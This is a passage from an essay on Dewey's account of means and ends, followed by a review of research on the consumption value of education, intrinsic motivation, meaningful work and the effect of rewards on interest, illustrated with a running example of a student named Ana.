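The fourth premise is the weak one. If a means is something a person values for what it brings about, then having effects isn't enough to make a thing a means. Dewey's own examples show why. Wind rearranges the sand in a desert, but nobody has that result as an end. He says elsewhere that a man at work doesn't ordinarily think about the fact that his profession feeds his family, though that may be its most important consequence. And someone who thinks about the hangover before opening a bottle of wine is considering a drawback of the wine, not treating it as a means to a hangover.

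With the fourth premise corrected, the argument still shows that any end may need checking for its effects and for what people must give up to reach it, but not that people value every end for its effects.

### How the view hardened

In 1916 Dewey still allows that some things are simply ends. In *Educational Values* he writes that some goods "are not good for anything; they are just goods". He gives the traditional reason, that asking what a thing is good for has to stop at something good for itself. A hungry, healthy child, for example, will eat without being taught about nutrition. Dewey also denies that education is a means to living, because learning is part of living well. He calls studies the ingredients of such a life. Ackrill later illustrated the same relation with putting and golf.

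By 1922 Dewey's tone has changed. He writes that ends are "literally endless", because each new activity has new consequences, and that means and ends are "two ways of regarding the same actuality". He also reverses the usual order by saying that an end-in-view is a means in present action, while present action isn't a means to a remote end. He mainly objects to the idea of fixed ends, which he traces to Aristotle's picture of nature, in which an acorn changes in order to become an oak. Scientists gave up that picture in the seventeenth century, and Dewey thinks moralists should have given up its human counterpart at the same time. That doesn't quite follow, since people can have purposes even if acorns don't. An end also doesn't have to be fixed for someone to value it for its own sake, since Ana may love her history course for its own sake this year and be tired of it by next summer.

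Dewey takes the argument furthest in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). In 1916 he had accepted that nobody needs to ask what some goods are good for. In the later book he holds that judging a thing's value always involves judging it in relation to means and consequences, and he calls "end-in-itself" a self-contradictory term. A desire, as he uses the word in this book, already combines prizing with appraising, so it is closer to a plan than to a craving.

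In *Dewey's Theory of Values*, McDonald argues that Dewey refined the idea of final value rather than abandoning it. He cites passages in which Dewey treats enjoyments as values "in and of themselves" and says that people strive for ends because they believe those ends have a value of their own. Dewey accepts health, for example, as a general end, which people arrive at through experience of disease and its remedies, but he denies that it is an absolute end, because it is one good among many in a life.

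McDonald seems right about enjoyment, so Dewey's harsh phrase from 1939 is probably about the word "end". If an end is by definition an aim formed by thinking about means, an end with no relation to means is a contradiction, like an unplanned plan. But this definition doesn't affect the pleasure of eating ice cream. After 1916, Dewey's account of judging became stricter, while his account of liking changed much less.

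### Comparing, enjoying and running short of time

In his discussion of school subjects in *Educational Values*, Dewey claims that comparing two goods turns both of them into means. He imagines a man who at different times enjoys talking with friends, a symphony, a meal, a book and earning money. While the man is enjoying one of these, nothing else could take its place, and the question of which is better doesn't arise. But if two of them compete, he has to compare them. According to Dewey, each then stops being an end in itself, and the man judges it by what it contributes to something else that matters more in the situation. A starving man will choose a meal over a concert, while a man who has just eaten and rarely hears music will choose the concert.

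This is true of some comparisons. Ana's history class and her supper with Bea might fall on the same evening. If she asks which would leave her less tired for the next day's shift, she is treating both as means to being rested. If she asks which she would be sorrier to miss, she is comparing two ends without considering what either produces. She might also ask which would make for a better week, and then either would be part of the week, as putting is part of a round of golf. Dewey's word "contribution" covers parts as well as causes. So comparing two goods requires some standard, but the standard doesn't have to be a further result.

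Dewey's second claim is that every subject, arithmetic as much as poetry, should at some time be enjoyable for its own sake. He thinks a pupil who has never enjoyed arithmetic will miss some of its uses. Enjoying a subject for its own sake, on this view, makes it more useful, so its two kinds of value are connected. Dewey offers no measurements, and the evidence on the effects of enjoying study is a separate matter. If he is right, the two benefits of Ana's course are less independent than they appeared. A dull lecturer would deprive her of the enjoyment, and might also leave her qualified to teach history without knowing much of it.

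An activity's usefulness can also lead to an interest in the activity itself. Dewey advises letting pupils discover that something they already want to do depends on being able to use numbers, rather than telling them how arithmetic will benefit them in the distant future. Their interest in the project may then carry over to the arithmetic.

The last claim is the most practical. Dewey says that pupils' absorption in Latin is enough to show that it has value for them, and their teacher doesn't have to name a future use. Because time is short, one may ask only whether other things of intrinsic value also have greater instrumental value. Usefulness is then a way to choose among subjects that already interest the pupils. Suppose Ana has one free evening and would enjoy pottery as much as history. The teaching qualification is a good reason to choose history, and choosing it for that reason doesn't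 make it less interesting. Dewey gives no rule for the harder case in which she would enjoy pottery more.

This advice is in some tension with Dewey's claim about comparing. If weighing Latin against another subject stopped both from being ends, neither would have intrinsic value by the time the teacher asked which was more useful. The advice makes sense only if pupils can go on prizing a subject while someone appraises it.

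### Where the justification stops

The usual objection to Dewey is that he has no source for the standard that appraisal requires. The objection relies on the point that a chain of explanations has to end at something good in itself. If nothing is good apart from its results, people's likings determine the ends, and reasoning can only find the means to them.

Dewey accepts that deliberation has to stop somewhere. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that judgment eventually meets "the brute act of holding something dear as its limit". The walker at the ditch doesn't ask whether breaking a leg is so bad. She could ask that on another day, if her caution were keeping her indoors, and she would then rely on other things she held dear. So each deliberation stops at something, but not necessarily at the same thing.

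Dewey's argument is a good reply to anyone who wants a single highest good. He also concedes that whenever people deliberate, they value something for its own sake.

A more radical defence would do without stopping points. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in 1965 that all value is extrinsic. For example, he says people can see that health is useful without first knowing what is good in itself, because illness gets in the way of whatever they are trying to do. Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and Intrinsic Goodness*, agrees that people can see this, but points out that it shows only that health helps them get what they seek, not that what they seek is worth having.

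The philosopher Paul Taylor saw no contradiction in a world where each thing is good only because of the next, without end. He described its inhabitants as "practical people" who know how to get things done but have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Conee replies that such people may judge things to be good, but their judgment doesn't make those things good.

Conee distinguishes several kinds of instrumental value and finds that all but one can exist where nothing is intrinsically good. For example, an inoculation that prevents a dreadful disease is useful even in a world that contains nothing good in itself. But the explanation of its usefulness still seems to end at suffering that people avoid for its own sake.

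Dewey has no reason to want Taylor's world. He says in *Educational Values* that life is "its own excuse for being" and that definite uses are justified only because they add to what people experience. An endless chain of uses would fairly describe the kind of schooling he disliked.

### Nissen's criticisms

Bruce Nissen (1977), in *John Dewey on Means and Ends*, argues that Dewey's attack on the distinction between means and ends fails, and so does Dewey's alternative. One of his criticisms is that Dewey never shows that the relation between means and ends is symmetrical. Driving to the golf course helps bring about the game, but the game doesn't help bring about the drive. Dewey could reply that it does in a way, because the golfer sets out with a game in mind. But by Dewey's own account, what the golfer has in mind is an end-in-view, which is an idea that comes before the drive, whereas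 the game itself comes after it.

He can also reply that the golf will be a means to something later, such as a good night's sleep. That is true, but it doesn't make the golf a means to the drive that preceded it. A chain of means and ends can extend in both directions even though each link runs only from means to end. Similarly, a person can be one relative's parent and another's child, but not both to the same relative.

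Dewey does establish a kind of two-way influence between means and ends. The walker's wish to be at the lake gives a log a use, so it is worth looking for one. The log's narrow end then gives her a reason not to go to the lake. Both influences matter to her decision, but they are different relations.

Nissen also objects that some means never become part of their ends, as oven gloves never become part of the loaf. Dewey's best examples are like flour, which does. Studies are ingredients of a life, and the bees he describes in *Aims in Education* build cells that the queen then uses for her eggs. Ana's bus ride is like the oven gloves, because if Bea offered her a lift to class, she would take it and lose nothing she cared about.

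Dewey's obvious answer is that means that aren't part of their end still have consequences. Even if a lie would save a man's soul, he says, it would also have the usual effects of lies on people's trust in each other. Those effects are a good reason to take the lie into account when deciding what to do, but they don't make it part of the end, which is the saved soul.

Dewey might also answer that he was making a recommendation. In much of his writing on schools, he tries to reduce the work that pupils merely endure for the sake of later benefits. He says it is nonsense to talk about a pupil's aim when a teacher dictates nearly every step, because the pupil is just doing one thing after another. This is attractive advice, but it goes too far as a description of means in general. Nissen suspects Dewey of coming close to a utopian belief that means necessarily resemble their ends, which isn't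 true of an injection given to improve someone's health.

Nissen also argues that people don't always prize the means as much as the end. Dewey says that people show how much they value an end by the care they take over its means, not by what they say about it. This is a sensible test. Ana checks the bus timetable every week, which is better evidence that she values the course than any amount of praise for it. But it doesn't show that she prizes the timetable, since she would forget about it as soon as she had her lift.

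Finally, Nissen accuses Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan for reaching it. The walker gives up the idea of jumping and takes up the idea of a bridge, but her goal is still the lake. Dewey's defence is stronger here. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he says that a wish becomes an aim only when someone works it out in terms of the means available. People had long wished for light without the trouble of oil lamps, but they could not act on that wish until Edison studied how to produce such light. Similarly, a couple who want a house may not know what sort of house they want until they have seen the plot and the builder's estimate. Planning does settle what the goal is when the goal is as vague as theirs, but the walker's goal was clear enough before she met the ditch.

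### What the argument supports

Dewey's claim that means and ends form a continuum has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, nothing is permanently a means or an end. People can value the same thing for its own sake in one situation and for its results in another, or in both ways at once, and they can reconsider any end when they learn what they must give up for it or what it leads to. On the strong reading, valuing a thing for its own sake is no different from valuing it for its results.

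Dewey's argument supports only the weak reading, and his own claims depend on the distinction. He could not claim that enjoying arithmetic makes it more useful if enjoying it and using it were the same thing, and the question about the shortness of time mentions both kinds of value. He also describes means and ends as two ways of regarding the same actuality, and Korsgaard's first distinction requires only that there be two such ways.

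The encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* describes Dewey as attacking the distinction between means and ends while stressing the value that something has on the whole, with everything counted. People need that total when deciding what to do, but it has parts. Elsewhere, the article gives the example of wood that is useful for making a violin, which is a means to music, which someone enjoys as part of a good evening. Anyone can add up the value of the whole evening and still know that the listener came for the music rather than the wood.

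Even the weak reading makes it hard to defend a fixed list of instrumental and consummatory activities. "Studying history" can't be permanently assigned to either category, because which one it belongs to depends on who is studying, when, and what else they could be doing. A classification would have to apply to a particular person's activity in a particular situation, and it would need revising when the situation changed.

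Dewey's idea that goals change roles along a continuum is less helpful for goals that are means and ends at the same moment, such as Ana's class, or an interview suit that pleases its owner and impresses an employer on the same morning. His remark about arithmetic is more useful here, because it concerns how one kind of value can affect the other while a person has both.

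## Education: separating enjoyment from later benefit

Dewey thought that enjoying a subject makes it more useful, but he didn't try to measure how much of its value lies in the enjoyment. Economists have tried, treating education partly as an investment, which takes time and money now and raises earnings later, and partly as consumption, like a concert or a holiday. A course's investment value is the extra income it brings, and its consumption value is whatever else the student wants from it.

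Consumption value isn't quite the same as final value. *The Consumption Value of Higher Education* (Alstadsæter and Sievertsen, 2009) defines it as the private, intended, non-pecuniary return to higher education. *Measuring the Consumption Value of Higher Education* (Alstadsæter, 2009) includes the joy of learning, meeting people and moving to a new city, but also status and the chance of interesting work after graduation. Someone who sits through a dull degree to get an interesting job is using the degree as a means, but economists still count the interest of the job as consumption value because it is a non-monetary return. Consumption value therefore covers both the enjoyment of a course and some of its results.

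### Pricing a course by the earnings a student gives up

Suppose Ana could take either history or bookkeeping on the same evening, and that history would add £5,000 to her earnings over the rest of her career while bookkeeping would add £9,000. She knows this and chooses history. History must then be worth at least £4,000 more to her than bookkeeping for reasons other than pay. The difference could be larger, because she might have chosen history even if the gap in earnings had been £20,000.

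Alstadsæter applied this reasoning to men who trained as teachers in Norway in the 1960s. Teachers' College and Business School required about the same school grades, and neither charged tuition, but business graduates earned far more. To estimate what students could have expected to earn, she used 1970 census data on 2,106 business graduates and 6,731 teachers. She averaged each group's pay by years since graduation and added up the income for the 30 years after a student began the course. She discounted later income because people value money less the longer they have to wait for it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the business career was worth about 1,021,000 kroner and the teaching career about 661,000, or 35% less. At 5%, the rate she used for her main estimate, the teaching career was worth 34% less.

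She then used earnings records up to 2000 to find out what men born between 1942 and 1951 actually earned. The teachers gave up 39%, partly because private-sector pay rose quickly in the 1980s. The lower figure is better evidence of what the training was worth to them, because students in 1965 could not have foreseen those pay rises.

Alstadsæter treats 34% as the minimum sacrifice, which is right only if the teachers could have earned as much as the business graduates. She acknowledges that a good teacher might have made a poor manager, that the business graduates may have been abler on average, and that some of them probably worked longer hours. Income tax would also have narrowed the gap. These would all make the real sacrifice smaller than 34%. She argues that the gap is too large for these factors to account for all of it, and she is probably right. But she doesn't claim that the exact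 percentage is reliable, and it shouldn't be taken too seriously.

A Danish comparison avoids the problem with tax. Hedeager Bentsen and Skaksen (2018), in *Consumption value in higher education*, studied people who could have entered either humanities or business, and took account of their marks in a range of school subjects. Ten years after enrolling, those who chose humanities were giving up roughly 29% of their disposable income. This figure covers one year, not a lifetime, but it suggests that the Norwegian result wasn't peculiar to teaching or to the 1960s.

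Both studies price one course relative to another. If Ana can't stand bookkeeping, part of her £4,000 is what she would pay to avoid it, and we can learn little from that part about how much she likes the Tudors. Similarly, some of the Norwegian teachers may have been only mildly interested in teaching but appalled by the idea of a career in business.

### What the sacrifice might be paying for

Forgone earnings show what a course is worth only if students know roughly what they are giving up. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, surveyed 488 undergraduates at New York University and found that, on average, they overestimated the pay of women with degrees in economics or business by 31% and that of men by 17%. They underestimated average pay in some other fields.

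Wiswall and Zafar used these mistakes to separate pay from liking. They asked each student how likely they were to graduate in each of several groups of subjects, and what they would expect to earn. They then showed the students accurate figures and asked again. Their model scores each subject roughly as a sum:

*value of a subject = taste for it + ability at it + expected life after graduation*

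A student's taste for engineering presumably doesn't change in the few minutes between the two sets of answers. Subtracting the first score from the second therefore cancels out taste and shows how much beliefs about pay and ability affect the student's plans.

Expected pay had a small effect on which subject students chose. If a student expected to earn 1% more from a subject throughout their career, the probability of choosing it rose by about 0.04% to 0.06% of its previous level. At that rate, a 10% rise in expected pay would move a student from a 20% chance of choosing economics to about 20.1%. Most of the differences in students' choices came from taste.

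But "taste" here is whatever is left once the model has accounted for everything else. Wiswall and Zafar explain that it includes enjoyment of the coursework, the appeal of the jobs a subject leads to, and the drawbacks of changing subject. Taste mattered much more for third-year students than for those in their first two years. This is probably because changing would have wasted much of the work third-years had already done, rather than because they had come to enjoy their subjects more.

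The result also depends on how much students dislike risk. When Wiswall and Zafar assumed that students didn't mind uncertain earnings, pay appeared to matter several times as much. Risk also complicates Alstadsæter's study, because Norwegian teachers had steadier pay than people in business, and a cautious student might have chosen teaching for the security. She notes that economists could count this as either investment or consumption. In this report's terms, the course is a means for that student, who chose it for a secure income.

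Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2025), in *The Value of a Degree*, tried to remove some of these other motives. They asked nearly 6,000 adults to choose between hypothetical educational paths. When earnings, protection against technological change and prospects for social mobility were the same, people on average would not give up any additional income for a university degree. This suggests that much of what looks like love of learning may be a wish for security or status. But this result is an average, and people who had degrees valued them more. The experiment also measured how much people value a degree, and someone can enjoy three years of studying without caring much about the certificate.

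Another possibility is that students never consider what an extra semester costs them. Behlen, Brade and colleagues (2026), in *Information Framing and Student Decisions*, tested this with 2,222 first-year students at a university in Nuremberg. About half of them answered a survey before term, and 80% of those respondents underestimated what graduates of their programme typically earned in their first year of work. The average underestimate was €9,968. Some students then received letters giving the true salary, while others received the same figure with a sentence saying that each extra semester could cost them about half of it. A follow-up survey began about six weeks after the first letter, and only the students who had read the extra sentence had more accurate expectations.

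Those students didn't pass more courses, but their first-semester dropout rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than the control group's 10%. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.080). It was larger and clearer, at 5.9 points, among students already likely to drop out. By the third semester the groups had similar dropout rates, so the letter seems to have made some students leave sooner without increasing the number who left.

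If students haven't noticed a cost, paying it isn't evidence that they think the course is worth it. This objection to the Norwegian study is weaker than it may seem, because the German students had already chosen their subjects, and someone who underestimates graduate pay by the same amount in every subject will still get the difference between subjects right. Most of the students who learned the true cost also carried on as before.

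### Looking for the enjoyment more directly

In *College as Country Club* (2015), Jacob, McCall and Stange point out that comparisons of earnings can't separate enjoying a course from liking the work it leads to. They instead studied which US colleges students chose and how those colleges spent their money. In 2007, four-year colleges spent an average of 51 cents on amenities such as student activities, sports and dormitories for every dollar they spent on teaching and academic support. The figure was 26 cents at the 10th percentile and 80 cents at the 90th.

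Jacob and colleagues used changes over time at 1,235 colleges. If a college spends more on its dormitories and then attracts more students than its price and teaching would predict, students probably value the dormitories. They also accounted for selective colleges turning people away. They found that most students, especially wealthier ones, seemed to value amenities, while only high-achieving students seemed to value spending on academic quality.

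This is good evidence that people enjoy being at college, but a student can enjoy the swimming pool without enjoying the lectures. The amenities may also have later benefits, since clubs and sports can teach skills that employers want.

*The Consumption Value of College* (Gong, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) estimates what students get from college while they are there by looking at their spending, rather than their choices of college or subject. It assumes that people prefer a fairly steady standard of living. Students at Berea College in Kentucky spent about half as much each year as they did after leaving. If they could have borrowed more and didn't want to, their college was presumably providing things they would otherwise have had to buy. In an invented example, a student spends $8,000 a year and expects to spend $20,000 a year after graduating. If we ignore interest and uncertainty,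 a steady standard of living would mean that college gives her about $12,000 worth of benefits a year.

The actual calculation allows for students' expected earnings, their attitudes to risk and how much more they wanted to borrow. It puts the consumption value of college at about $14,000 a year on average. Including this value raises the expected rate of return on a degree by nearly 20%. Berea mainly takes students from low-income families and charges them no tuition, so the figure may not be typical.

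Gong and colleagues count only benefits that replace something a student would otherwise pay for. Playing frisbee on the lawn counts because it can replace a trip to the cinema, but pride in being a student largely doesn't. For Ana, an evening studying the Tudors would count to the extent that it replaced a theatre ticket she would have bought. If no purchase could replace the satisfaction it gave her, the method would miss the part of the course that is most clearly an end for her.

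Researchers can also ask students directly. In *Money or Fun?*, Belfield, Boneva and colleagues (2016) surveyed 885 secondary school pupils in the UK. The consumption value that pupils expected from further study explained about half of the variation in their plans to go on to higher education, and predicted those plans better than expected earnings did. In *College Major Choice and the Gender Gap*, Zafar (2013) asked second-year students at Northwestern University what outcomes they expected from different subjects. Enjoying the coursework and gaining their parents' approval influenced their choices most. A method that looked only at forgone earnings would have counted both as consumption value, although a student who picks medicine to please her father may not enjoy it.

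Together, these studies are strong evidence that students care about more than pay. They provide much less evidence about how much of students' other motivation is enjoyment of learning. Zafar's questions come closest to measuring this because they cover coursework separately.

### Whether enjoyed study becomes more useful

The sums so far treat enjoyment and later benefit as separate amounts. If Dewey was right about arithmetic, enjoyment also increases the later benefit. Psychologists have studied something similar, called intrinsic motivation, which means doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

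The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis, *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014). It pooled 183 sets of results from earlier studies of schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45 depending on the comparison. A correlation of 0.3 would mean that differences in motivation account for about 9% of the differences in performance. The link was stronger for the quality of what people did than for the quantity.

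These are correlations, so they don't show that enjoyment improves performance. Pupils may enjoy arithmetic because they are good at it, or a good teacher may make them both happier and more skilled.

Studies that follow the same students over time can at least show which comes first, but their results conflict. In *A Self-Determination Theory Approach to Predicting School Achievement over Time* (2014), Taylor and colleagues studied high school and college students in Canada and Sweden. Intrinsic motivation was the only kind of motivation that consistently predicted achievement over a year, after allowing for students' starting achievement. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Achievement in Mathematics in Elementary School* (2016), Garon-Carrier and colleagues followed 1,478 Canadian children from about age 7 to age 10. Children who did well in mathematics enjoyed it more later on, but enjoying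 it didn't predict better achievement afterward.

The difference may be due to age. A seven-year-old does the arithmetic the teacher sets, whether or not it is fun, while a college student who enjoys a subject can spend more time on it. If so, the Canadian and Swedish students are a better guide to Ana, who decides how much to read between classes. But neither study can rule out other causes, such as a change of teacher or trouble at home.

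An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Intrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning* (1996), Cordova and Lepper had elementary school children use computer activities that taught the order of operations in arithmetic. Some children got the material in abstract form, and others got it as part of an appealing story, sometimes with personal details or minor choices added. The children who got the stories enjoyed the activities more and learned more in the same time. This supports Dewey quite directly, though the stories may have helped partly by making the rules easier to understand. The experiment also covered only a short series of lessons and did not measure how the children used arithmetic as adults.

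It is well established that people who enjoy studying tend to do better at it, and there is some evidence that making study more enjoyable can cause students to learn more. None of these studies follows students long enough to show whether learning more leads to a better career.

### When the values of Ana's course add up

In the earlier example, Ana's enjoyment of the history course was worth 3 to her and the prospect of teaching was worth 4, for a total of 7 before costs. Suppose schools look only at the certificate, and she would pass even if the course bored her. A dull lecturer would then reduce the course's value to her by 3, and losing the qualification would reduce it by 4. These losses add up to 7, so it makes sense to attribute 3 of the 7 to enjoyment and 4 to usefulness.

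But suppose she would learn less from a dull lecturer and be a weaker candidate for teaching jobs, so that the prospect of teaching would be worth only 2. The dull lecturer would then reduce the course's value to her by 5, with 3 lost in enjoyment and 2 in prospects. Losing the qualification would still reduce it by 4. These losses add up to 9, although the whole course is worth only 7, because 2 of the 7 depend on both the enjoyment and the qualification and are counted in each loss.

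The values can also interfere with each other. If preparing for the exam makes the classes less fun, cancelling the qualification would give Ana back some enjoyment. If that extra enjoyment were worth 1, she would lose only 3 overall, and the two separate losses would add up to 6 rather than 7.

In any of these cases, the money Ana gives up to study history could still be a fair guide to the course's total worth to her, but it can't show which case she is in. To find that out, someone would have to change how enjoyable the course was and see whether her learning changed, as Cordova and Lepper did with arithmetic.

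If enjoying the classes makes Ana a better teacher, her enjoyment is both a means and an end, as the course is.

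## Meaningful work: how usefulness and enjoyment affect each other

Ana's nursing is a conditional end, because she would take no pride in it if it stopped helping patients. Economists and psychologists have studied how strong that link is in ordinary jobs by changing what a task is for while leaving the task itself the same. They have also studied whether pay or other rewards change how people feel about the work itself, by adding rewards to things people already liked doing.

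### The same task with and without a purpose

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Their task was to click on the centre of each of the 90 cells in a medical image, which took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents, so most people would eventually decide that another image wasn't worth doing.

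All the workers did the same task at the same rates of pay, but each group was told something different about the task. The first group watched a training video in which they were thanked and told that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. The second group was asked to mark "objects of interest" without being told why. The third group got the same instructions as the second, but was also told that nobody would keep their work.

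| | Told the medical purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled at least one image** | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| **Labelled five or more** | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| **Cells marked within two pixels of the centre** | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Knowing the purpose most clearly affected how many people labelled five or more images. It had no clear effect on accuracy. Workers who expected their labels to be discarded were less accurate, but they also knew that nobody would check, which is a reason to be careless even for someone who doesn't care about meaning. These workers didn't rate the task as less meaningful than workers who were told nothing did, and Chandler and Kapelner concede that the warning may not have worked as intended.

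In a survey at the end, American workers who knew the purpose rated the task 1.3 points more meaningful on a five-point scale, but only 0.3 points more enjoyable. These figures are rough because only people who finished the task answered, but they suggest that a purpose can make work more meaningful without making it much more enjoyable. In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019) criticize psychologists for treating pleasure as the sign that people value an activity for itself. They point out that most medical students don't enjoy learning anatomy and most athletes don't enjoy lifting weights.

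Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) had already found something similar in a laboratory study, *Man's search for meaning*. They paid students to build Lego models, again at a falling rate. In one condition, named after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who has to push the same boulder uphill for ever, the experimenter took the finished models apart while the student built more. Students in the less meaningful conditions had much higher reservation wages, meaning they stopped working while the pay was still fairly good. The same happened in a second task, in which students searched sheets of random letters for two identical letters in a row.

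According to the blog post *Looking for Meaning in Lego* (2008), which reproduces part of the paper, the Lego experiment had 20 students in each condition, all men at Harvard. That is a small and unusual group. Chandler and Kapelner tested whether the findings hold in a real labour market, and report that their results match where the two studies are comparable. This is good support for the general claim that people will do more of a task, for less money, if it has a point. Their study doesn't repeat the Lego experiment, though, because its workers marked cells and nobody destroyed their finished work in front of them.

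Neither study shows that people came to value the task as an end. A worker who clicks on tumour cells to help researchers may care only about the help. If so, she would be pleased if software could mark the cells instead, whereas Ana would mind if a machine took over her dressings. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski describe an attitude much like Ana's in a gardener who wants a beautiful garden but wouldn't hire someone else to produce it. They call a motive "internal" if the person cares about the activity, its result and the connection between them, and "instrumental" if the person would accept any convenient way to get the result. An experimenter could find out which kind of motive the online workers had by offering them the same pay to let software finish the image.

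Suppose a healed wound is worth 5 to Ana whoever dresses it, and dressing it well herself is worth another 3. If a machine takes over, she loses only the 3. If the dressings turn out to be useless, she loses all 8, because no wounds heal and she has nothing to be proud of. The 3 depends on the 5, but not the other way round. Someone who wants to know how much Ana values nursing as an end should therefore ask what she would lose if a machine took over, because her answer about useless dressings would combine the two amounts.

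### Rewards that weaken interest

A job can also become more useful to the person doing it, usually because somebody starts paying for it, and this can make it less enjoyable. In experiments published in 1971, Edward Deci paid college students to solve puzzles they already enjoyed, and they became less interested in such puzzles when no money was on offer. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) offered a "Good Player Award" to nursery school children who liked drawing. Once the awards stopped, these children drew less than children who had never been offered one, and while working for the award they drew less interesting pictures. Psychologists call this loss of interest the undermining effect.

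Suppose Ana teaches first aid at a community centre on Saturdays, unpaid, and the enjoyment is worth 6 to her. The centre starts paying her, and the money is worth 4, but her enjoyment falls to 4 because the class now feels like another shift. Her Saturdays are now worth 8, which is more than before but less than the 10 she would get if her enjoyment had stayed the same. When the centre's funding runs out and the pay stops, she is left with 4, less than she started with. Someone who first measured her enjoyment at that point would wrongly conclude that, apart from the money, Saturdays had never been worth more than 4 to her.

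Schwartz and Wrzesniewski draw a similar lesson about research methods. If a school offers a teacher a bonus for good test scores and the scores rise, the bonus may have created her motive to work for money, so the rise doesn't show that she had that motive all along. The children in the drawing study, for example, weren't drawing for awards until someone offered them one.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much the effect matters. Cameron and Pierce combined the results of existing experiments in 1994 and concluded that the effect was minimal and of little importance for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, reply that this analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong. They rely on their own meta-analysis of 128 studies, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*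 (1999).

That meta-analysis measured both how much people continued an activity once they were free to stop and how interested in it they said they were. Rewards for doing the activity at all reduced continuation by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 means that about two-thirds of the people without a reward would continue longer than the average person with one. The drops in reported interest were less than half as large, at 0.15 for doing the activity and 0.17 for completing it. Positive feedback, by contrast, made people more willing to continue.

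The gap between the two measures matters for adding up values. People who stop when the reward stops may have lost interest, or they may just think they have done enough for now. *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, a review by Fishbach and Woolley, describes a study in which people briefly slackened after receiving a bonus, apparently because they felt they had earned a break, and then returned to their earlier effort. If breaks like this explain much of the 0.40, the rewards reduced the activity's worth as an end by less than that figure suggests.

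The experiments also differ from most jobs because employees expect to be paid. Fishbach and Woolley argue that rewards do most harm when they are unexpected or unsuited to the activity, and that failing to pay people who expect payment can reduce their interest. In one experiment they describe, a small payment reduced interest in a task when the experimenter called the task a favour, but not when he called it additional work. Larger payments did not reduce interest in either case. In another experiment, online workers who learned that their next task would pay extra expected to enjoy it less, but then enjoyed it more. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski acknowledge that the large meta-analysis by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford suggests rewards can improve performance even when people are intrinsically motivated.

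Both sides of the dispute may be partly right, since the average effect of all rewards can be small even if some rewards do real harm. Ana's monthly salary probably doesn't spoil nursing for her, but a payment of 50p each time she sat with a frightened patient might well spoil it, because she already does this without thinking of it as an extra that the hospital buys.

### Mixed motives at West Point

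Experiments with puzzles and drawings last hours or weeks, while a career lasts decades. In *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* (2014), Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues looked for a similar effect over a much longer period. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, train for four years and then owe the army five years of service.

Schwartz and Wrzesniewski write that the researchers followed a sample of 10,238 cadets from ten consecutive entering classes for up to 14 years. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation* instead gives 11,320 cadets in nine classes. Pacific Standard's *Looking for a Promotion?* explains that the researchers left out the class of 2003 because it had answered different questions.

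The academy had surveyed the cadets at the start of their first year about their reasons for coming. The surveys listed 31 reasons and let cadets rate as many as they liked, according to the paper's description, quoted in Bownds (2014), *Motivation not improved by multiple motives*. The researchers counted wanting to be an army officer as an internal motive and wanting a good job later as an instrumental one. They then compared the answers with whether cadets graduated and became officers, whether the army considered them for early promotion, and whether they stayed on after their compulsory service.

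Cadets with stronger internal motives did better on all three outcomes, but these motives helped less when cadets also had strong instrumental ones, such as wanting a job later. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that among cadets without the instrumental motive, 50% of those without the internal motive stay on, compared with 70% of those with it. Among cadets with the instrumental motive, the figures are 45% and 58%. The internal motive then adds 20 percentage points in the first group and 13 in the second.

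In these figures, cadets with both motives do worse than cadets with only the internal motive but better than cadets with only the instrumental one. The study's title and abstract emphasize the first comparison. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski acknowledge that the results could instead mean that internal motives soften the bad effects of instrumental ones, but they consider the harm done by instrumental motives the main finding.

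According to the abstract, the results suggest that multiple motives damage persistence and performance. This is a causal claim, and the study can't establish it by itself because nobody assigned the cadets their motives. A health coach who writes as Coach Stevo made this objection in a blog comment, *Extrinsic motivation doesn't work* (2014), and added that the surveys weren't standard measures of motivation. He is right on both points. The researchers themselves say that the surveys had no question about whether being a cadet was valuable in itself. The closest item was about wanting to be an officer, and someone can want that while hating being a cadet.

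Staying in the army is also an odd test of motivation for cadets who came to get a good civilian job, since those who leave after five years and get one have done what they set out to do. Early promotion is a fairer test because ambitious officers would presumably want it whether they planned a military or a civilian career, but those who already plan to leave may not try very hard for it. The graduation result is the hardest to explain by career plans, since dropping out helps neither group. But cadets with many reasons for coming may still have differed from the rest in family income or in their other options.

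Other workers seem to benefit from having two motives. In research by Adam Grant that Fishbach and Woolley describe, paid firefighters who both enjoyed their work and wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those with only one of these motives. Paid fundraisers with both motives made more calls in a week and raised more donations. These findings are also correlations, so they don't prove that a second motive helps, but they are evidence against a general rule that it hurts.

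The difference may be that helping people is part of what firefighters do, while a later job in business has little to do with commanding soldiers. If so, how closely a second benefit is connected with the work matters much more than the number of motives. Ana's wish to help patients would then support her pleasure in nursing, but nursing in order to move into hospital management might compete with that pleasure.

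### When an activity feels like its own goal

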